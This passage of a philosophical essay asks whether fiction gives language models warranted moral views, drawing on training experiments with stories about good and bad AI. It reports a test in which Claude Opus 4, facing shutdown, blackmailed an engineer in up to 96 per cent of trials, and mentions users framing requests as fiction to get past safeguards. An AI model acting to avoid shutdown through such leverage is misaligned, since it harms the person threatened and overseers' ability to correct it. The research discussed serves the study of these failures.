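A model that chose at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the figures of 45 and 51 per cent don't show a settled preference for bad behaviour. The last row and a further experiment are much more striking. The researchers trained the ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them from artificial documents. In the situations the documents covered, the model made the bad choice about 1 per cent of the time after training on documents about good AI, and 74 per cent of the time after training on documents about bad AI.

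Some of the effect lasted after the models were trained as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Oddly, the model given bad examples throughout its training also did better than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its training data included a lot of it. If so, removing villains from the training data could be a mistake.

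Two sets of fiction worked far less well than the artificial documents in these experiments. One was 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include well-behaved AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other was nearly 29,000 stories about an invented virtuous being, set in many places and periods.

Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. Unlike the documents, the stories were mostly not about the kinds of situation in the test. Much of their text was also scenery and plot, and a small model may be unable to apply an example from a raft on the Mississippi to a question about its successor. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, it supports Borstner and Todorović's complaint that novels bury their arguments in irrelevant details.

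### Stories written to order

Anthropic got better results from stories it had designed for the purpose. In one of its tests, a model working for a company learns from emails that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in up to 96 per cent of trials.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's longer technical report, trace this mainly to the text the model learned from before it became an assistant. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not covered this kind of situation. They think it therefore treated the emails as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would. In a similar test, a Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as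 one would expect if the model was drawing on stories about other AIs.

In a sense the model was right, since the researchers had made up the company and the affair. An actor who plays a blackmailer threatens nobody, and people can imagine something without doing it. But a model acts by producing text. If it were connected to a real email account, it would send the same email whether or not the text it was continuing was fiction, and the threat would be real. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, points out that people exploit this when they get a model to ignore its safeguards by saying they are making up a story.

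Kutasov and colleagues tried to change how the model predicts an AI character will behave. They had a language model write stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional, and none was specifically about blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator described the AI's thoughts and the reasons for its decisions.

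Training on a large set of these stories and of documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, but this doesn't show how much the stories contributed. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to a set of other documents cut the rate of bad behaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. The researchers don't know what made the stories work, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have done as well.

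Showing the AI's reasons may be part of the explanation. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples thought about its values before refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Tice and colleagues' documents also explained why the AI had rejected the worse option, whereas Huck's AI companion was often not even the main character.

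A model can learn from human characters too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about people. In one experiment, the characters showed their preferences only through body language and manner, but the trained assistant expressed the same preferences in words. Characters who resembled the assistant had more influence on it. This could be a problem for anyone who hopes that a model will learn from the best people in great literature. The character in *Othello* who most resembles an assistant is Iago, a subordinate whom everyone calls honest and who spends much of the play giving advice. If the finding applies to Shakespeare, which is far from certain, a model might learn more from Iago than from Desdemona.

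### Frequency in place of truth

It is now fairly clear that stories can change how a model behaves, but the no-evidence argument is about warrant, not influence. A billion tokens of extra training moved one model to 1 per cent and another to 74 per cent, depending on which documents the researchers chose. Since the method worked in both directions, we can't infer that a disposition is good from the fact that a model acquired it in its training.

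We can see from the loss what the training does respond to. Suppose that 100 passages in the training text begin in the same way, with a charming officer who tells the heroine that his rival has wronged him. In 70 of them he turns out to be lying, and in 30 he is telling the truth. If the model gives "lying" a probability of p, and "telling the truth" the rest, its total loss at this point is:

−70 log p − 30 log (1 − p)

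This is lowest when 70/p = 30/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. The best prediction is the frequency in the text. If novelists had made 90 of the 100 officers liars because seducers were in fashion, the best prediction would be 0.9, even though real officers were no different.

A careful human reader would give less weight to ideas that writers had copied from other fiction. But in a language model's training, a novel about Chancery by someone who knew the court only from Dickens counts as much as *Bleak House*. Every later story about a computer that refuses to be switched off also counts, even if its author knew about computers only from films about Hal.

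Novels that contradict each other can all be part of the training data, and Stolnitz's complaint that nobody minds such contradictions is literally true of training. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind* both contribute to the loss, and a model can reduce its loss on both by predicting cruel masters in one kind of context and contented slaves in the other. When someone asks for the model's own view, its answer depends on which context the question resembles and on its later training.

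This is less worrying for facts than for morals. A model that trains on novels about slavery usually also trains on laws, court records and testimony from people who escaped it. These sources are largely independent and broadly agree, so a model has to reflect what slavery was like to predict them well. No such records exist of what Mrs Jellyby owed her children. A model could learn at most what people have written about such questions, and how often.

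Frequency isn't the only thing that matters, even in training. Tice and colleagues greatly changed their models' behaviour with 1 per cent of the text, because those documents were about the relevant subject. Documents that came late in training also had more effect. But a document's relevance and timing have nothing to do with whether it is correct.

Elkins notes that novels are especially unsuited to learning by frequency, because a detail that appears once may matter more than one that appears on every page. Likewise, a moral that appears once may matter more than one repeated throughout the book. In Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Nearly everyone they meet takes slavery for granted, and so does Huck, who believes he is helping to steal someone's property. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is. Then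 he remembers how good Jim has been to him, tears up the letter and decides he will have to go to hell. The passage takes about a page, and a model that predicted the rest of the book perfectly could still fail to capture its importance.

### Are good dispositions enough?

A developer might answer that none of this matters. People who want an assistant that doesn't blackmail engineers may not care whether it has a warranted belief that blackmail is wrong, as long as it behaves well. Similarly, parents who read a three-year-old a story about sharing don't expect the child to come away with a justified belief about distributive justice.

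Developers do not have to trust the stories either. Anthropic decided that an AI should accept being shut down, rather than learning this from fiction. It wrote the decision into the constitution and then had a model write stories to match. Any justification for the lesson has to come from the reasons behind the constitution, because the stories only pass the lesson on.

This is a good reply, but it concedes most of what Stolnitz claimed, because on this account fiction supplies neither the moral truth nor any evidence for it. The reply is more favorable to Sidney, who thought that poets were superior to philosophers mainly at moving people to act well. It also covers only stories that developers have chosen for their morals, not the 60,000 works of fiction in Books3, which nobody selected on those grounds.

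Training on stories may also have given models some understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after Anthropic trained it on situations like the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. That limits the value of such training, since an agent will meet unfamiliar situations. The models trained on stories did better, behaving well in a test that the stories didn't mention. Vidmar tests understanding of a moral principle by whether someone can apply it in relevantly similar situations, and by that standard these models had begun to understand something. However, Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, which suggests that it had partly learned to describe a character.

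Even a model that applied its principles perfectly would depend on whoever chose them. Tice and colleagues say that deciding which values to give an AI is beyond the scope of their work, and no experiment of this kind could settle it. If someone in Huck's town had written stories to fit its moral standards, Huck would have posted the letter in them, and a model trained on enough of those stories would probably have posted it too. Anthropic's standards are far better than that town's, but they may be wrong somewhere, and stories written to fit them are unlikely to reveal where. Twain's novel could at least lead a reader who shared the town's opinion of slavery to doubt it, because she might hope that Huck would tear up the letter.
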